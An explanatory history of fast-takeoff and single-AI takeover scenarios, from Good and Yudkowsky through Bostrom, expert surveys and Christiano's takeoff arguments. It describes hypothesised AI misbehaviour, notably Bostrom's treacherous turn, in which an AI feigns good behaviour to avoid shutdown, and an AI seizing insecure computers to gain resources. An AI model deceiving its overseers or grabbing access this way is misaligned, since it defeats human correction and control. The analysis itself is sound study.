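# Fast-takeoff and single-AI takeover stories after the arrival of language models: their decline and partial return

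## The story of a single AI that improves itself and takes control

Single-AI takeover is a scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system, acting as one agent, seizes control of the world from humans. In the classic version, the system uses its skill at designing AI to improve itself, which makes it better at designing AI, and by repeating this it surpasses every rival and human institution within days or months. From about 2008 to 2018 this was the best-known account of catastrophe in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. Attention then shifted toward accounts of gradual change and of many AIs interacting, first among specialists and more visibly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 and 2026 rapid self-improvement became a central topic again, now as something that large companies might bring about by automating their own AI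 research.

People who have followed these shifts disagree about what caused them. The decline may have come from better arguments, new evidence about how AI develops, or merely a change in which dangers come easily to mind. Any verdict depends on what the original authors claimed, and they made several claims that can be true or false independently.

### Good's argument of 1965

The fear of machines taking control is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and at some stage to take control. Turing described how such machines might learn and improve. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on breaking German codes during the war, added that machines could improve rapidly by designing better machines. He sketched this idea in 1959 and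 gave it its lasting form in 1965.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He expected that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

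Good's deduction leaves the pace open. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits inside two years. If each design instead takes twice as long as the last, the tenth takes 512 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. Good's premises are compatible with both, and they don't specify whether the loop runs inside one machine or through a whole industry of them. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates the argument as a chain in which each AI creates the next, and calls the process recursive self-improvement even where humans still do almost all of the work. Writers after Good added the idea that one machine would do it alone, and quickly.

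### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was chief among them. His version of Good's machine was the "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand and rewrite its own code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that a seed AI would begin in a primitive state, but that even a primitive mind could need a tremendous amount of machinery. He ruled out starting from an unintelligent core, and held that self-improvement would help only once the program had some general intelligence to apply. Retellings often reduce this to a small program that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence.

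Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI's progress would be explosive because its self-improvement would be strong rather than weak. Human culture is weakly self-improving, in that knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brain doing the work stays the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because its gains would also improve the system producing them. Yudkowsky expected this to be feeble at first. Early on, the AI would do no more than an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes code run faster without changing what it does. Much later, the AI and its programmers would make the same kinds of improvement, though the programmers would still be better at it. The AI would drive its own development only after that.

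The idea that there would be one AI rather than a population comes from the same paper. Yudkowsky argued that humans work in groups because no single brain can grow past a fixed size. An AI could expand onto more hardware, so a project might never see a reason to divide its computers among several minds. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

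A typical version of this story appears in *Intelligence explosion*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place. An AI of nearly human ability gains extra computing power and searches more deeply. It invents a machine that assembles materials atom by atom, has the parts made with manufacturing technology it can access over the internet, and turns a stretch of bedrock into a supercomputer. It uses the supercomputer to redesign its own methods of reasoning and abruptly becomes superintelligent.

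### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended this picture against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that its capability would increase within weeks or hours ("fast") and inside a single system ("local"). That system would then be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

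Yudkowsky used mathematics to argue that the takeoff would be fast. If a bond pays ten dollars a year and the owner spends the interest, the total interest paid grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and becomes exponential. He argued that recursion similarly speeds up a process that is already exponential or faster. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements should therefore either peter out or blow up, much as a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones and runs away at 1.0006. Steady progress between these extremes would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. His example of petering out was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of rules that revised its own rules, which made some gains and then stalled.

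He used biology to argue for the other outcome. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, yet humans build civilizations and chimpanzees do not. Evolution had evidently not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. An AI might also suddenly gain far more resources, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, that could be enough to turn slow self-improvement into runaway growth.

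Hanson answered that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare shifts to a faster rate. Anyone can write an equation that explodes by picking two of those factors and ignoring what slows them. The objection has force, since Yudkowsky himself did not think one could solve such equations for a real AI, and the simplest family of them allows more outcomes between stalling and exploding than he acknowledged. For example, if growth is proportional to the square root of what has accumulated, the total rises with the square of time, so it grows without limit but never takes off.

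Hanson objected mainly, though, to the claim that the takeoff would be "local". He imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team devoted to building tools for building better tools. The team produced working hypertext and video conferencing, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the team's ability to build better ones.

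Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute stemmed from different views of what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a few deep insights into how a mind should work, which a lone genius or a single project could find and keep. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a vast stock of particular knowledge and skill, which would favour whoever could draw on everyone else's work. He calculated that even twenty insights in a row, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

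So the two men also differed over whether AIs could trade. Two AIs that learned separately what an apple is would hold the concept in different internal languages, Yudkowsky argued, and most developers would find it easier to teach a new system from scratch than to import what another had learned. Hanson took this for a habit of academic visionaries. Commercial developers would converge on common standards, share content, and rise together. (Readers have since scored these side predictions against what happened, and disagree about who did better.)

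Hanson also expected fast growth. He guessed that an economy of emulated human brains running on computers would double in size every week to every month, while the world economy of the time took about sixteen years. Yudkowsky conceded that a FOOM lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had kept secrets for that long before. By the end, they disagreed much less about speed than about locality, which Hanson called "the real sticking point".

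In 2008, Hanson approved of someone working on the takeover scenario. But he worried that people overestimate the likelihood of dramatic stories, and that this very dramatic one would draw too much attention away from other important futures. His argument against the single-AI story was about salience, meaning how readily something draws attention regardless of its probability. Anyone who later attributes the story's decline to salience must also consider that salience may have caused its rise.

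### Bostrom's chain

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its most systematic form in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's hope, as the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarized it when the book came out, was that humans, who "get to make the first move", might set the starting conditions so that an intelligence explosion would be survivable.

Bostrom's model of speed is a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives as follows: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or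 days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. (Later writers tend to use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for anything from days to months.)

From there the argument runs in steps:

1. One project builds an AI of roughly human ability and pushes it past a "crossover", after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI.
2. Its capability leaps from around the human level to far above it while other projects are still well short of the crossover. This is the discontinuity, a jump far above the earlier trend.
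3. The leap gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
4. The AI uses the advantage to stop all competitors, and the world becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for an order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
5. The goals of that one agent then settle the future. If its makers failed to give it goals that humans can live with, nobody is left who could correct the mistake.

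Bostrom uses the idea of a "treacherous turn" to explain why nobody would notice a dangerous AI beforehand and switch it off. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers, and which is clever enough to understand its position, has reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would shut it down or alter it if it behaved badly. It no longer has that reason once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour during testing is therefore poor evidence of how the AI will behave afterwards. Hanson had attributed the same idea to Yudkowsky in 2008, summarizing his view as being that an AI's values when weak reveal little about its values when strong.

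Some of these steps depend on a sudden jump in capability far more than others. The treacherous turn depends on it heavily, because if capability rose gradually, there should be a long period in which AIs are cunning enough to attempt deception but too clumsy to succeed, and their makers would catch them. The claim that humanity gets only one try also depends on a jump. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, a slow takeoff leaves time to find and fix faults in safety methods before the systems become much more powerful. The move from decisive advantage to singleton needs only an AI that wants to use its lead, not a jump. The worry about goals doesn't require a jump either. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans.

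A decisive advantage could come from a sudden jump in capability, but also from rapid growth along a smooth curve. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next and capability doubles every sixteen years, the leader is about 2 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times, even though growth has stayed on trend throughout. Bostrom reasoned similarly when he compared the likely length of a takeoff with the number of years between one country's first nuclear weapon and the next country's. Hanson's position therefore depends heavily on trade and imitation, because when capability doubles every week or month, followers can stay close to the leader only if its ideas steadily leak to them.

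Bostrom's argument that a new human-level AI might be easy to improve, or have "low recalcitrance", drew objections at once. He had suggested that such an AI might improve rapidly by reading the internet at high speed, or because its owners could cheaply buy it far more hardware. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked why the AI would not already have read most of the internet before it reached human level, while it was still rather stupid and improving gradually. Likewise, if more hardware was cheap and useful, the developers would have bought it earlier. Another participant agreed that a promising project would attract a lot of effort, but saw nothing in the chapter to suggest that a single project could rival the rest of the world in improving its own system. Both were questioning Bostrom's argument, and the second said its conclusion might still be true.

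### Three questions in one

In the classic story, AI goes from human level to far beyond it very fast, it gets there by a jump rather than along a trend, and only one agent matters at the end. These three ideas fit together well enough that many readers accepted or rejected them as a whole, but the people who argued about them most closely kept them separate. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, has a separate section on the choice between local and distributed explosions.

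Growth can be fast with many agents. In 2008 Yudkowsky described and rejected a scenario in which AIs trade knowledge and skills, none of them could do the work alone, and the whole economy undergoes a "collective FOOM". Hanson's economy of emulated brains is another example of fast growth with many agents.

A takeoff can also be slow and still have one winner. A company that is slightly ahead could earn slightly more, buy slightly more computing power with the proceeds, and after thirty years own or outclass everyone else. Hanson listed this kind of cumulative advantage among the factors that let one competitor pull away. The two-year FOOM lies between this and the classic story. It is slow enough for governments to react, but still local if its makers keep it secret.

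Speed and discontinuity are also separate properties. A capability that doubles every month for two years grows almost seventeen-million-fold without leaving its trend line. A jump can also happen without an explosion after it, as when an optimizing compiler that works on its own code gains, say, 50 per cent in a single step and never improves itself again. And a jump need not produce a single winner. If one laboratory publishes a powerful new method and fifty others adopt it within weeks, the whole field jumps at once.

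Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose arguments did much to shift opinion away from the classic story, later defined "slow takeoff" by the growth of world output. A takeoff that is slow by this definition can still be fast by ordinary standards. The length of takeoff in Yudkowsky's forecast also depends on when one starts counting. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at a few hours to a few years.

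Answering all three questions the opposite way does not guarantee safety either. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a forum post on the 2008 debate, grants Hanson's view that progress would be slow, many organizations would share ideas, and growth would be peaceful. It still predicts that keeping biological humans alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources, and that property rights probably would not protect them for long, given that farming peoples displaced nomadic ones by force. Someone who gives up the single-AI story may therefore come to expect a different catastrophe and be no less worried.

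### What arrived instead

The AI systems that came to dominate the field from about 2020 look little like a seed AI, which was supposed to grow by redesigning itself. They are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train to predict text on a very large body of writing and then train further to converse or to act. The training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, a web of simple connected units. A model's skill is stored in those numbers rather than in lines of code that it could read and rewrite. Most of its ability comes from human writing and from training runs that a company plans and pays for.

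Believers in seed AI had thought neural networks were among the systems less likely to cause an intelligence explosion. *Recursive self-improvement*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, lists them among the architectures that would find it harder to improve themselves, because they weren't designed to. Language models can still take part in a loop like Good's by writing the software and running the experiments that go into their successors. But that loop depends on a company's staff, computers and months-long training runs, unlike one in which a program improves itself alone in a basement.

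## What lost prominence, what replaced it, and when

A catastrophe scenario can decline in several ways. People may talk about it less or think it less likely, or researchers may stop planning their work around it. One can happen without the others. For example, people may stop discussing a scenario because everyone already knows it, even though they still think it just as likely.

The evidence for a decline comes from surveys and the testimony of people who took part in the discussion. Yearly counts of words such as "foom", "singleton" and "recursive self-improvement" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would measure attention directly. The surveys and testimony are enough for rough dates, and they also show that the history was rather different among specialists in AI risk than among AI researchers at large.

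### 2014 to 2017: a famous story that few AI researchers believed

After Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, his chain from human-level AI to singleton was the standard account of how AI could end in catastrophe. AI researchers expected much milder outcomes. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on "artificial general intelligence" (AI with the broad abilities of a person), members of a Greek professional association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 170 people, or 31 per cent, answered.

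Respondents had to assume that machines could one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within a set time after that point. The median estimate was 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty years.

Even these figures may overrepresent believers. People from the Oxford conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median for two years was 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the most-cited authors. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that the least speculative people thought the whole issue stupid and never returned the form.

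Machine-learning researchers gave a similar answer in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, of whom 352 (21 per cent) answered. The survey defined human-level AI more strictly, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after reaching that level was again 10 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent.

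The paper reporting these results was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods. So the classic story was at its most prominent while most AI researchers thought its central event improbable. AI researchers had never generally believed in a two-year leap to superintelligence, so the later decline can't have been a decline in that belief.

### 2018 to 2021: rival scenarios

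Many specialists in AI risk had entered the field through Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, but by the end of the 2010s they were also considering other catastrophes. Christiano made his case for slow takeoff in 2018, and in 2019 Tom Adamczewski was already writing about how the arguments for worrying about AI had shifted.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to find out which of the competing stories specialists believed. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, including people at the institutes where Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked. Seventy-five answered, or 56 per cent. Clarke and his colleagues asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to give the probability that each of these scenarios was the cause:

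- **"Superintelligence".** "A single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, and the future then contains very little that humans value.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all say over the future. Christiano described this in 2019.
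- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. This also comes from Christiano's 2019 essay.
- **War.** Humans destroy themselves in a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, a danger that Allan Dafoe set out in 2018.
- **Misuse.** Someone uses AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose, as Holden Karnofsky had discussed in 2016.

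The median answers for the five named scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 per cent. A sixth option, covering everything else, had the highest median, at 20 per cent. Specialists had spread their expectations over half a dozen possibilities, some of which nobody had yet described in public, and no single scenario had replaced the old story.

The respondents also disagreed with one another. Each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and the middle half of the answers for the single-AI scenario ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). But takeover by AI in some form remained a leading worry. The median respondent gave the single-AI scenario and Christiano's two scenarios a combined 50 per cent.

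In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, 69 per cent of survey respondents reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most direct evidence that specialists had lost belief in the scenario.

One weakness of the figure is that it depends on people's memory of what they used to think. The scenario also combines speed, a single agent, hostile goals and total domination, so a respondent could have lowered the estimate by doubting any one of them. The estimate may also have fallen without any such doubt, because it measures the scenario's share of the total danger. Suppose that in 2014 a researcher gave a 9 per cent chance to catastrophe from a single AI and 1 per cent to all other AI catastrophes, so that the single AI accounted for 90 per cent of the danger. If by 2020 the researcher had read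 about war, misuse and influence-seeking AIs and raised the combined chance of the alternatives to 21 per cent, the single AI's share would have fallen to 30 per cent, even though the researcher still gave it a 9 per cent chance.

Clarke and colleagues wrote that respondents might merely have come to expect other catastrophes to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. They added that almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and that the single-AI scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest. In 2021, then, the single-AI scenario still had the largest literature, though specialists no longer thought it more likely than its rivals.

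### ChatGPT, and the surveys on either side of it

Two nearly identical surveys happen to fall on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that had helped run the 2016 survey, repeated it in the summer of 2022. It contacted about 4,271 authors and received 738 responses, or 17 per cent (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It ran the survey again in October 2023, drawing on six publication venues instead of two, and received 2,778 responses from about 18,500 working addresses, or 15 per cent (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists what happened between the two surveys: the release of GPT-4 and several rival chatbots, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first moves toward regulation by several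 governments.

In each survey, a random subset of respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument described a version of Good's loop in which AIs do almost all research, and said that within less than five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts then asked them, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

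| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Number who answered | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The share of respondents who gave the argument at least an even chance was 51 per cent in 2016, 54 per cent in 2022 and 53 per cent in 2023. With so few answers each year, a real change of seven or eight points could go unnoticed, but a collapse would have been visible. The clearest change came between 2016 and 2022, when answers shifted from both extremes toward "likely". Much of that shift had reversed by 2023.

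Other subsets of respondents gave probabilities directly, supposing that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological improvement, for example tenfold, was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years in each survey. Within thirty years, it was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in the later surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in the journal version of the 2024 paper that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility "substantial credence".

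People tend to guess in round numbers, so a median can stay the same even when opinions change. In 2022, the AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the first year of chatbots, that date was 2047, but their expectations of what would happen after human-level AI had hardly changed.

These questions don't show how many researchers believed in a single-AI takeover. The argument respondents read is about "AI systems" in the plural, allows up to five years for the loop, and doesn't require a jump. Hanson could have called it likely while rejecting all of Yudkowsky's views on locality. The surveys also don't track specialists in AI risk. In 2023, only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts.

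The 2023 survey also included a new question about which dangers from AI deserved concern over the next thirty years. The five most often rated a "substantial" or "extreme" concern all involved AI under human control. Of 1,345 respondents, 86 per cent gave one of those ratings to the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 79 per cent to manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent to dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73 per cent to authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71 per cent to worsening inequality.

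AI Impacts hadn't asked this question in earlier years, so the answers can't show that chatbots had displaced takeover as a worry. Respondents may also have scored a scenario highly because they thought it likely, or because they thought it would be terrible. Fear of losing control had not faded. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a median chance of 10 per cent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, so the comparison ends less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

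### Attention and research agendas

It is harder to establish how far attention fell than what people believed, partly because attention can be measured as an amount or as a share. As an invented example, suppose ten people write about the single-AI story in 2014 and a hundred do in 2023, while the number writing about AI risk overall goes from twenty to two thousand. The story has gained ten times as many writers but fallen to a tenth of its old share. Public interest in AI did grow enormously after ChatGPT, so someone who remembers the story fading may be remembering a smaller share rather than fewer writers.

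The surveys are even less informative about research agendas, since respondents gave probabilities and priorities but didn't describe the assumptions behind their own work. Support for the field as a whole rose, with the proportion of machine-learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority going from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023.

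Some specialists shifted their focus deliberately. Clarke and colleagues urged researchers to work out the neglected scenarios in detail, because respondents thought them about as likely as the one that had received the most scrutiny. Others may have changed course for practical reasons. Once researchers could experiment on language models, they had good reason to study them, whatever they thought of Bostrom's chain. Researchers can therefore drop the single-AI story without having decided that it is false.

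### 2025 and 2026: the return

Rapid self-improvement came back first as a forecast about research. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought) that AI capable of accelerating research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They disputed the common view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI has the goals its makers intend. AI takeover is one of ten headings in their list of challenges, along with others on new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the moral standing of digital minds.

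*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a company automates its own AI research, appeared in April 2025 and soon became a point of reference. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a survey of forecasters that year helped track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities, which leads to a range of dangers.

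The older version of the story also had a public revival. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became an instant bestseller. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. Sales and gestures like this are good evidence of attention, but little evidence of how many readers were convinced.

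A white paper in September 2026 carried more weight because the group that wrote it included Geoffrey Hinton and other winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026) reported on it for the news site Axios in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The group warned that AI able to automate its own development could pack a year's worth of advances into weeks. They pointed to evidence that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to do research tasks and a sizable share of the engineering. They estimated that once models reach the level of expert researchers, a single developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

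The authors called such an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. But they thought there would be little time to react if it did begin, and asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, and ways to pause certain AI work. Some of them help run the companies concerned, so they know the evidence first-hand but also have an interest in their work appearing important.

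By November 2026, Dan Williams, who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, had described an outlook shared by many people in AI safety. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarizes it in three claims: AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. All three claims are about speed, and none requires a jump above the earlier trend or a single AI that ends up in charge, so someone can hold this outlook and still expect many rival AIs.

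Even within this outlook, people disagree about how soon the intelligence explosion will come. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

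## The view that arguments changed minds before chatbots existed

Christiano published his case against a sudden leap in AI on 24 February 2018, four years and nine months before ChatGPT's release. On the same day, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, announced a collection of the arguments for expecting such a leap. She said she had found none of them very compelling so far, and remarked that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. Over the next two years, other researchers worked out how much of Bostrom's chain of argument depended on the leap.

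These dates give some support to the view that better reasoning caused the decline. The critics drew on economics, the history of technology and the logic of the original argument, without relying on how chatbots behaved.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* starts from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an overwhelmingly powerful AI would have almost as much impact. If both are true, a very powerful AI will transform the economy before an overwhelmingly powerful one exists. Christiano expected AI that could raise world growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent, and thought the gap would probably be years rather than months or decades.

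The argument depends on many people trying to build powerful AI. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Somebody would therefore have built it. He thought that even the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee, if designed to be useful, could have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But by the time anyone can build such an AI, competitors should have ones nearly as good.

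He treated recursive self-improvement the same way. Before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, which will already have sped up research. In his account, the explosion still happens, but progress accelerates in the lead-up to it. The explosion may come sooner than in the classic story, because weaker AIs will have been helping with the research.

Sammy Martin, who defended a similar view on LessWrong in 2020, described two kinds of technology that are exceptions to the rule. So few people worked on powered flight in its first years that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs before anyone else made one. Nuclear weapons had huge resources behind them, but a chain reaction does not occur at all until many pieces are in place. AI has far too many well-funded developers to resemble early flight, and the dispute is about whether it resembles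 nuclear weapons.

### The four-year and one-year doublings

Christiano gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The three hypothetical paths below all start from a world output of 100, after a long period of ordinary growth, and end with a one-year doubling.

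| Growth before the one-year doubling | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% every year | 100 | 119 | 141 | 168 | 200 | 400 | Slow |
| 3% every year | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 225 | Fast |
| 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 100 | 103 | 113 | 136 | 190 | 381 | Fast |

On the "slow" path, output quadruples in five years, whereas it now takes about twenty-five years to double. The last path counts as fast because output rises by only 90 per cent in the four years before the final doubling, even though annual growth has reached 40 per cent by then. People living through it would have had plenty of warning, so Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff covers much more than Yudkowsky's FOOM.

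A fast takeoff would also be nearly without precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, after never having doubled in as few as four thousand years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records are sparse. No other period qualifies, not even the Industrial Revolution. The rarity of precedents is only partly reassuring, since the earlier case seems to coincide with the start of farming, and believers in an intelligence explosion expect a change as basic as that. Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

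### How often technologies jump

Grace's collection grew into AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which answers the arguments for a jump one at a time and lists what would make each convincing. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.

One of these arguments is that developers can copy an AI cheaply once they have it, so the first human-level system would soon become millions. AI Impacts answered that this is true of all software. A better audio player can spread to every computer at once, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one. Another argument is that intelligence may come down to one simple algorithm, which somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and large jumps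 are still rare.

The group was more cautious about the intelligence explosion. It granted that a feedback loop could come to look like a jump, even if each step was only a little faster than the last. But feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world, so it wanted a specific reason to think this one would. It concluded that no argument it had seen justified putting the chance of a large jump in AI much above the low base rate for all technologies, but it called the question open.

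AI Impacts set out to measure that base rate in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). Researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, found historical data on what each had improved, and extended the earlier trend. They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, and an invention took it to 800 five years later, that was a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

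They examined 38 trends in this way and found at least one jump of ten years or more in twenty of them. In total, 63 events produced 88 such jumps. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where it should have been. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

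The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their counts are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more. This supports Christiano, but some of the other results do not. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, and that large, clear ones accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them such a change came together with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow.

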